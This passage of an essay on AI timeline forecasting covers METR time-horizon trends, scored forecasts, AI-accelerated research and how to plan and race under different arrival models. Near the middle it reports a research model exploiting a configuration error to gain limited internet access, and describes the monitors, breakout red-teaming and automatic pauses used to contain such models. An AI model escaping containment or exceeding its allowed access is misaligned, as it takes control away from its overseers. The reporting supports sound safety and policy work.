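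Individual models have not been far from the steeper trend line. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, so it arrived two months earlier than a four-month doubling time would predict. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not find the model's upper limit with those tasks, but judged the model roughly on trend.

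The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. METR warned from May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds longer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error in those estimates could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks and so underestimated how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler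 has asked for the data to check this.

A cumulative-progress model predicts a steady line. A model in which advances arrive at random is harder to reconcile with that line, unless the advances are numerous and small. But *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the data about equally well, and their forecasts differ widely.

### A curve that was supposed to flatten

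In one notorious example, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, eight months before the date on the paper, so by the paper's account growth was already slowing.

A logistic curve is at half its final height when it is steepest. The paper's curve is steepest in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of roughly two hours, so it implies a ceiling of about four hours. But METR had published a horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2 five days before the paper's date. METR had also enlarged its task suite, which may explain part of the difference. Eleven days after the paper's date, it published a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

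Ge and his co-authors also built a second model, which allowed more growth. It treats the horizon as the product of a model's basic ability b and the boost r that it gets from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ · b(t) · [1 + γ₂ · r(t)]

Both b and r follow S-curves, and the γs are constants. In the fit, basic ability rises fastest in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The resulting curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The figures for GPT-6 Astra show no sign of flattening. The seven-month exponential was also much too low.

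In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of official forecasts that solar power was about to level off. He agrees that every exponential flattens eventually, but "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". He recommends Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about what drives the trend. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the law gives a median forecast of seven more years of growth, with a 22% chance that growth ends within two.

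The paper is more careful than its reputation suggests. Its stated aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and it describes continued exponential growth as plausible. It also lists weaknesses in its own comparison. It fits the simple curve to horizons in hours, whereas METR fits their logarithms. In hours, the models released before 2024 barely affect the fit because their horizons were only minutes long, which leaves a short, almost straight stretch of recent data that many S-curves can fit. METR's related reason for not fitting a logistic at all is that tiny changes in early data produce wildly different ceilings. The version for the machine learning conference ICML, *Position*, nevertheless has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

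The second model is closer to the missing-ideas view than to the usual threshold models. Ge and colleagues prove that when several S-curves multiply together, growth can look exponential as long as a new curve begins before the last one levels off. Sustaining that growth would require further breakthroughs as important as reasoning. The events of 2026 show either that reasoning could drive much more progress than the fit implied or that something else began driving it, but they don't show what will happen when the current methods stop producing gains.

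### Forecasts scored in October 2026

Most forecasters made the same mistake as the Wharton group, though usually a smaller one. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of predictions with what happened. Many of the predictions came from LEAP, a panel on which AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) answer the same questions.

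| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
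| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of the panel, so most others missed by even more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Todd estimates that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

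He gave two reasons for his errors. First, AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay on the new trend or return to the old one, so he often forecast a number halfway between the two. AI stayed on the faster trend. Second, he had misread how benchmark scores rise. If each step of progress doubles the odds of solving a problem, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 18%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

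FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in nine months. That is very fast even in terms of odds, which rose 24-fold. This may be partly because many of the problems are similarly hard, so a model that can solve one can soon solve most of the rest.

The table's five misses are less independent than they look, because a forecaster who underestimated the slope after 2024 would get every row wrong. Todd was also right, along with most forecasters, that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. His one possible overestimate is revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion at the leading companies by the end of 2026.

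The scores are therefore evidence against threshold models that use the old slope, but evidence for the general method of extrapolating trends in inputs and capabilities. They have little bearing on Davidson's calendar-year prior, which makes no prediction about benchmarks or revenue.

### Two Millennium problems in one autumn

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a result in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his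 forecast "pure fantasy".

How strongly this counts against the researchers' models depends on how they expected such results to arrive. A researcher who assumed a constant hazard with a median of 2054 would have given about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. A colleague with the same median who thought that AI needed four successive advances, each taking a random time, would have given less than 0.01%. Both would have been surprised, but the colleague would have much more reason to abandon his model, because requiring several steps makes early success very unlikely.

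A constant hazard taken from the historical record does no better. AI Impacts' figure of 1 in 170 a year for a notable conjecture, which Davidson used, gives odds of about 1 in 2,000 that mathematicians would settle two or more of the six remaining Millennium problems in any one year. The real odds were even lower, because these problems were harder than most. The chance of a proof clearly rose when a new input, AI labour, became available. This is the clearest case so far of a smaller event contradicting a rate that depends only on calendar time.

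The proofs can be seen as the result of smooth progress, in which mathematical ability rose steadily and people noticed when it passed a famous problem. AI had won gold at the Olympiad in July 2025, disproved an old conjecture of Erdős in May 2026 and nearly exhausted FrontierMath by September, so the weaker versions that Christiano expected did appear first. The proofs can also be seen as a sudden jump, because the number of Millennium problems solved by AI had always been zero and so showed no earlier trend, but the first success on such a measure will always look like a jump.

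In the other, the steady measures gave no warning of this. A 50% horizon of one working week does not suggest that AI could settle questions on which mathematicians have spent whole careers. A 40-year career is about 2,000 times as long as a week, and at one doubling every four months, the horizon would take until about mid-2030 to grow that much. METR warns that horizons differ between fields by several orders of magnitude, and a mathematician can let AI try many approaches and check every step by computer. Still, anyone relying on METR's trend line for software would have expected the Riemann proof to come years later.

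Capability seems to have climbed fairly steadily, if steeply, which supports Christiano, but it remained almost impossible to predict when it would reach a particular achievement, which supports Yudkowsky. Even if the growth rate in a threshold model is well measured, the threshold can be wrong by enough to shift the arrival date by decades. The results also weaken the missing-ideas view somewhat, since many people would have said that solving a Millennium problem required a new idea.

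### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The time horizon and the mathematical results show what AI can do, while METR's autumn assessment concerns the feedback that could accelerate progress. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their historical rate. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining its performance data, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

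METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. The historical rate also depends on the dates chosen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, which already falls within the faster trend that surprised Todd, so the doubling comes on top of that earlier acceleration.

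Mowshowitz also discusses whether this was a single jump or a new slope. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing as before. The unreleased models also lie on a steeper line, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which favours a new slope. People outside the companies also see progress later and in larger steps than people inside, because they see only the models that a company chooses to release.

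In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, since METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their model of compute, automation and research taste. Even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

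Others were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecasts many in the field follow, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In May, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

For the new forecast, the group kept its model and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations give a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The median moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because this implies that the speed-up grew more slowly than in a typical remaining simulation. Simpler methods that extend recent trends give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

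Discarding simulations that don't match the data is a reasonable way to learn from it, but here it leaves fewer than one in 25 of the aggressive runs. When an observation falls that far into a model's tail, the model's equations may be wrong. If they are, the surviving runs match the past year for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach a firm conclusion.

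The other possibility is that the observation is wrong. If AI's share of the acceleration is 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.4. At the bottom of that range, little has changed since May. At the central figure, the factor has grown from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, and the part above 1 is doubling every 3.3 months. The 2027 date depends a good deal on which of these is closer to the truth, which outsiders cannot check.

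Cumulative models can thus produce badly wrong forecasts even though they contain no randomness. Fast growth gives a narrow range of dates, but that range is reliable only if the growth rate is right, and feedback compounds any error in the rate. Kokotajlo's predicted dates held up better than his predicted speeds. In August he had given 80% odds that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, and his new view falls near the start of that range.

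METR's estimate supports the feedback that threshold models assume and is hard to reconcile with a fixed yearly chance of transformative AI. Davidson's model can accommodate the estimate if AI labour counts as extra researchers, because each calendar year then contains more trials. Benson-Tilsen's question about original thinking remains open for the missing-ideas view.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling without much faster compute growth rules out the strongest version of the claim that experiments limit everything, a version he has seen economists defend, but those limits could still appear later. He considers the question open and describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

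### Google, OpenAI and work that is hard to check

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra compute and organisational investment.

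This is what a cumulative model without much feedback would predict. It also shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed since the October report, or he may have meant something looser than what the report described. He gave no measurement, so the October figures remain the better evidence about Google.

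Google and Anthropic could both be right about themselves, since they use different indexes and may use AI differently in research. That would fit Lorica's lower figure of 1.4 for the wider field. Forecasters should give more weight to the leading company if they want to know when the first company will automate its research, and to the average if they want to predict effects on the whole economy.

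Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to dispute the time-horizon forecasts. Todd had used general benchmark scores to extend METR's line to newer models. At an 80% success rate, his method gives horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its employees' real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

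If real work lagged the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, the forecast dates would move back by five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, but the forecasts would otherwise hold. But Naam also finds that between June and October the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than the forecasts predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and AI may be able to do a researcher's whole job much later than the benchmarks suggest. The finding covers only one company, though, and four months is a short period for judging a growth rate.

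In its November update, METR found a similar gap on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

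These gaps are the best current evidence that something is still missing. But scores on the test-design task have also improved. METR rated the best models of a year ago as "clearly below the bar" and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". If scores keep improving without a change of method, judgement will look like one more threshold that can be reached by increasing inputs. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so this part of the dispute may last longer than the argument about coding did.

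## When and how much to prepare

Governments, companies and researchers have to decide how to prepare before anyone settles these disputes about measurement. The right timing depends partly on which kind of model is correct. If a hazard-rate model is correct, transformative AI arrives by chance and could come at any time, so preparations always have to be ready. Under a cumulative-progress model, they only have to be finished before progress reaches the threshold.

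### Readiness under a constant hazard

Suppose transformative AI arrives by chance at a constant hazard rate h. Being caught unprepared costs L, and staying ready costs c a year. Readiness might mean an emergency team, tested shutdown procedures and officials with the legal power to act. A year of readiness saves hL on average, so it pays whenever

hL > c

With h = 3%, L = 100 and c = 1, each year of readiness costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by 3. Preparing is equally worthwhile every year, because none of the three numbers changes. Waiting for a warning sign doesn't help, because there are none in a memoryless process. The average wait is 33 years, so staying ready throughout costs 33 on average, compared with 51 for starting after ten years and 100 for never preparing.

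With these figures, readiness is worthwhile at any hazard above 1% a year. Ord's forecast starts at about 3.5% and Kokotajlo's from early 2026 starts at 11%, so readiness is worthwhile under both. Davidson's calendar-year prior gives only 0.27% for the coming year, so under it readiness is worthwhile only if the loss from being caught unprepared is at least 370 times the cost of a year of readiness. Anyone who thinks the loss could include human extinction will put it far higher.

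The calculation assumes that readiness prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only a third, it would just break even at 3% a year.

How much to spend is a separate question, because the most useful precautions come first and later ones add less. Suppose each unit of yearly spending removes 63% of whatever loss remains, so that spending s leaves a loss of L·e^(−s). The total yearly cost, s + hL·e^(−s), is lowest when

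s = ln(hL)

With L = 100, the best budget is 1.1 a year at a hazard of 3% and 2.3 at a hazard of 10%. More than tripling the hazard only about doubles the budget, so people who disagree sharply about dates may disagree much less about spending if they agree on what is at stake.

A planner who does not know the hazard rate should eventually stop preparing. If she uses Davidson's formula with one virtual success and a starting chance of 1 in 33 per year, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 100 after 67 years without arrival, and from then on preparing costs more than it saves.

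Some preparations take years, and transformative AI may arrive before they are finished. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the chance of that for a project of D years is 1 − e^(−hD). A five-year project at a hazard of 10% a year has a 39% chance of being too late.

| Hazard per year | One-year project too late | Five-year project too late | Ten-year project too late |
|---|---|---|---|
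| 3% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 30% | 26% | 78% | 95% |

Starting a project later does not improve its odds of being finished before transformative AI arrives, but shorter projects have better odds. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, a five-year project must be worth 1.5 times as much as a one-year project to be the better choice, and at 30% a year, 3.3 times as much.

### Preparing for a threshold

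Now suppose that AI becomes transformative when effective compute has grown by exactly four orders of magnitude, and that it grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so transformative AI is eight years away. If preparation takes three years, the planner can wait until year five and pay for three years of preparation instead of eight. The measurements of effective compute that let her wait are worth up to 5 units to her. With a constant hazard, they would be worth nothing because they wouldn't change what she does.

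In reality she does not know the threshold. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between two and six orders of magnitude above today's level. The midpoint is still four, but transformative AI could now arrive at any time from year four to year twelve. If she starts in year five as before, she finishes in year eight and has a 50% chance of being too late. After year one, each year of delay saves 1 unit but adds 12.5 percentage points to her chance of losing 100 units. She should therefore start in year one, four years earlier than if she knew the threshold was four orders of magnitude away.

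A longer lead time makes this worse. If preparation takes six years, she is late even if she starts today, and there is a 25% chance that AI arrives before she finishes.

In general, a planner whose preparation takes D years should start once the chance of arrival in the year after she would finish exceeds c/L. She should not base the decision on the current hazard, which in the example is still zero on the day she should start.

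Measured levels also give less warning when progress speeds up. A warning level set 1.5 orders of magnitude below the threshold gives three years' notice if progress is half an order of magnitude a year, but only 18 months if progress is twice as fast. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is therefore a reason to set warning levels lower than past trends suggest.

### The case against waiting for a signal

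A staged plan works only if people recognise the warning level and act on it. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they won't. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

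Yudkowsky argues that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone learns at once that it is socially acceptable to leave.

He predicted that there would be many signs of AGI's approach but no clear warning, because people could dispute every sign short of AGI itself. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Outsiders are even worse placed to see a breakthrough coming, because its date depends on what the best-informed project knows.

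Yudkowsky also doubted that confident claims of a distant date rested on any model. At one conference, most of a panel of leading AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists offered tentative answers.

Yudkowsky claims in the essay that warning signs may exist, but that people won't agree on what they mean in time to act together. This argument does not depend on a constant hazard, which would rule out any warning even in principle.

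The autumn of 2026 fits his prediction fairly well. OpenAI welcomed the world to the "AGI era", and people kept disputing whether AGI existed. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic, but much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

He was less accurate about the heads of major AI groups, whom he expected to keep dismissing fears of catastrophe until the end. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

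Yudkowsky's argument is strong against waiting for a sign that everyone accepts, but weaker against waiting for one that a single organisation has chosen in advance. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. A somewhat arbitrary signal could work too, if the people who must respond to it had rehearsed their response.

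### Triggers chosen in advance

Company safety frameworks are meant to create such signals. The UK government's 2023 paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes how a company would define risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific precautions at each one, and prepare to pause if those precautions are not in place.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

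OpenAI's models have since reached both levels. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

A major advantage of capability triggers is that people can use them without agreeing on when, or whether, AGI will arrive. But lead times are still a problem. A company that finds a Critical capability in a model it is training needs safeguards immediately. If those take two years to build, somebody must have started two years earlier, when models were much weaker. Yudkowsky had challenged anyone proposing an alarm to say how much time it leaves and which projects should start only then. OpenAI lists what to do at its thresholds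 but does not estimate how much time would be left. The company's leaders can also reject their safety advisers' recommendations, though a board committee oversees them.

A trigger also works only if it measures the right thing. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes that models above 10^25 pose a systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under these two laws. But 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold, often far below it. A regulator who relied on that threshold alone could miss some of the most capable models in the world.

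OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that each company commit not to cross agreed limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan points out that a limit on loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

Sarma and colleagues suggest more direct triggers. In their view, planners should give up assumptions that depend on transformative AI arriving late once AI can complete multiweek software projects alone or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon was about one working week in September. If horizons double every four months, the best models would reach two weeks in January 2027. But horizons of this length are hard to measure, and a government may not count a 50% success rate as "can complete". The research trigger is no clearer, because the share of code AI writes is a poor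 guide to how much of the research it does.

The RAND review therefore recommends tracking several imperfect indicators at once, much more often than once a year. It also recommends different timing for different decisions. Governments can adjust workforce policy when they see jobs disappearing, but they need to base security measures on AI capabilities and take them before the damage appears.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a system that combines triggers with constant readiness. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and again before its public release. Other defences run all the time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Monitors track everything that the most capable research models do, and teams of models try to break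 out of the isolated environments to expose weaknesses. If a model reaches the internet, the work pauses automatically. Staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, and output also stops if the control system fails.

In September the monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. A capability threshold could not have predicted the date of the configuration error, because such errors are much more like chance events. This incident therefore called for a response capability that is always ready. However, OpenAI strengthened these safeguards only after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company does not claim that its containment is unbreakable, and most of the evidence about how well the system works comes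 from OpenAI itself.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that planners should not pick one date. He thinks well-informed people disagree so much that everyone's forecast should be about as broad as his own, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that equally capable colleagues who disagree are very unlikely to be right.

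Ord warns officials not to use this uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear won't help, since it will probably last until the events themselves. Planning only for the most likely period is also a mistake. Even the most likely presidential term in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast had only a 35% chance, so a plan for that term alone would be wrong about two times in three.

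He recommends hedging towards early arrival, giving it more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Governments, academics and civil society should do more of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk hedge enough, perhaps too much.

Owen Cotton-Barratt set out much of the theory behind such a hedge in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015). He argued that people should generally favour working early and working on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join the work later.

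Work that others will do later can reverse the best way to divide work now. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival 80%, and each doubling of the work done for either case brings the same benefit. A community has ten units of work to assign now. If nobody will add anything later, it should assign two units to early arrival and eight to late arrival. If others will later add 30 units for late arrival, it should instead assign eight units to early arrival and two to late arrival now. The totals would then be eight units for early arrival and 32 for late arrival, which still match the probabilities.

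The example assumes that later work can replace work done now, which is not always true. Money spent in 2035 cannot create a research field that already has ten years of work behind it. Ord's case for slow projects depends on work of this kind, such as founding organisations, training students or rising through a government department. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to start a field called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

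Ord's clearest calculation is for a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival. His examples are successes he knows personally, so they are poor evidence of how often slow projects succeed.

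If transformative AI arrived late, the world would also have changed by then. By 2035 the United States would be in its third presidential term from now, other companies might lead in AI, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want. Ord therefore favours slow projects that do not depend on who holds power today, and he is more open to policies that look impossible now.

### Slow work that nobody funds

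Benson-Tilsen pointed out in his 2023 essay that funders can neglect slow work even when their beliefs are correct. Suppose twenty funders all correctly believe that the best use of the next dollar is a project that helps if AGI comes within ten years. If each funds its top choice without checking what the others are doing, the fast projects get far more money than they can use well, and projects that would help in thirty years get nothing.

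The shortage then sustains itself. People stop proposing slow projects because they expect no money, and funders who see few good proposals conclude that there is little to fund. One neglected project he had in mind was raising human intelligence so that more capable people could work on AI safety.

Funders can avoid this by asking what the whole field lacks instead of what matters most. Individuals do not each have to prepare for every possible arrival date. Someone well placed to help within a year can do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution can take it, as long as others prepare for the remaining dates.

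### If the date is 2027

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. People who agree can accept all of Ord's reasoning but use different numbers. If transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving within five years, a five-year project keeps only 20% of its value. It must then be five times as good as the best immediate option, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's numbers. Ord's essay came out seven months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

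Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI is one to four years away, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend, but they take this as a reason to hurry rather than give up.

The reply is serious but not decisive. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a narrower milestone than Ord's transformative AI, and there may be a delay between the two. The forecasters also moved their dates several years later and then back again in less than two years. Someone who gives equal weight to the 80% figure and to Ord's 20% should expect a five-year project to keep half its value, so it is worth starting only if it would otherwise be at least twice as good as the best immediate option. Ord thinks people's best options are often several times better than their second best, so some slow projects would still meet that standard, most likely those that produce something useful in their first year.

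The choice of model matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse. Funding an emergency team that is never needed wastes its budget, but failing to found a field is harder to reverse, because a government that later needs experts in that field cannot hire them at any price.

| Decision | Planned for a constant hazard, but progress accumulates | Planned for a measured threshold, but the level is wrong or the date is chance | What limits the damage |
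|---|---|---|---|
| Standing response capacity | The early years cost more than they save, and the team may be too small when the hazard rises | The team may not exist when AI arrives | Keep a small team at all times and enlarge it at warning levels |
| Research fields | Steady funding gives the field time to mature, but it may grow too slowly near the end | Funders wait for a warning and start a ten-year task with a few years left | Start now, whatever the forecast |
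| Regulation with triggers | If regulators leave out triggers, the same rules burden weak models and may be too light for strong ones | The trigger fires late or never, as with models trained below a compute limit | Use several measures, and let regulators act without them |
| Individual careers | Someone in long training may ignore signs that little time is left | Someone who cut training short for a predicted date has fewer skills if it passes | Specialise, and rely on others to cover other dates |

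## Racing, slowing down and pausing

The companies and governments building AI help determine when it arrives, though planners mostly take the date as given. How fast these developers go depends partly on what they expect their rivals to do, which depends on how they think AI arrives. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s, using models of firms racing for a patent.

### What a head start is worth

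In the models of Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Reinganum (1982), a firm's chance of success depends only on what it is doing now. If u is its current research effort and a is the effectiveness of that effort, its hazard rate is

h = a · u

This process is memoryless, so a firm with ten years of failed research has no advantage over a newcomer that works as hard. Since no firm can get ahead, none has a reason to give up. Doraszelski (2003) explains in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* that knowledge has no value in such models and so cannot affect the firms' strategies.

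In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues examined nearly the opposite case in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their first model, the hazard depends only on experience w, the total time a firm has spent on the research:

h = μ(w), where μ rises with w

Some models of research races assume that the research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both continue to the end. In these models, the slightest head start makes the firm that started later drop out at once.

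Suppose the prize is worth 100, research costs 2 a month, and each month of experience adds 0.1 percentage points to the monthly hazard. A firm working alone expects to spend 79 to win 100. If two firms start together and never quit, each expects to spend 56 for an even chance of winning, and that chance is worth only 50. After about three months, though, the least productive period is over, and continuing is worthwhile even against a rival that never quits. The firm that starts first reaches this point first, and its rival can foresee this, so the rival does not enter.

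A follower has reason to stay in the race if it can hope to take the lead. It can have that hope when the research has two stages and it may finish the first before the leader, or when firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay.

Doraszelski combines current effort with accumulated knowledge z:

h = a · u + b · z^ψ

dz/dt = u − δ · z

Here b is the effectiveness of past work and δ is the rate at which the firm forgets. If ψ is above 1, each addition to knowledge helps more than the last. Setting b to zero gives the memoryless model.

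He solved the model numerically and found that a firm tends to reduce its effort as its knowledge grows, because that knowledge gives it a chance of success even when it does little. The follower therefore eventually works harder than the leader, although it may work less early on if ψ is above 1. He gives the example of Celera Genomics, which set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome before the Human Genome Project did. The project brought its target forward from 2005 to 2003, but Celera still completed a draft in 2000.

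Models from 1987 in which firms must complete several steps, each taking a random amount of time, instead predict that the follower works less than the leader and tends to fall further behind. These models correspond to the view that transformative AI still requires several missing ideas, with each idea as a step in the race.

The choice of model also changes what a developer loses by pausing alone. Take two equal AI developers, one of which stops for a year at the start of the race:

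- In a memoryless race where each has a 2% monthly hazard, the rival has a 21% chance of finishing during that year. Otherwise the race restarts level, so the pause lowers the developer's chance of winning from 50% to 39%.
- If experience counts as in the patent example, the chance falls to 34%, provided the developer returns and never quits.
- If AGI needs a fixed, known amount of work and both developers work at the same speed, the chance falls to zero.

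A developer who believes in a known threshold therefore has the most to lose from pausing alone.

Fudenberg et al.'s first result fits AI poorly, since several companies have stayed in the race while behind the leader. In their model the loser gets nothing, whereas an AI company in second place can still sell its AI systems, learn from the leader and hope to overtake. Doraszelski's model seems to fit better because it allows for a consolation prize and for catching up. But none of these models includes the possibility that the invention is dangerous.

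### The hazard of catastrophe

From here on, "hazard" means the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI, rather than the chance that somebody builds it.

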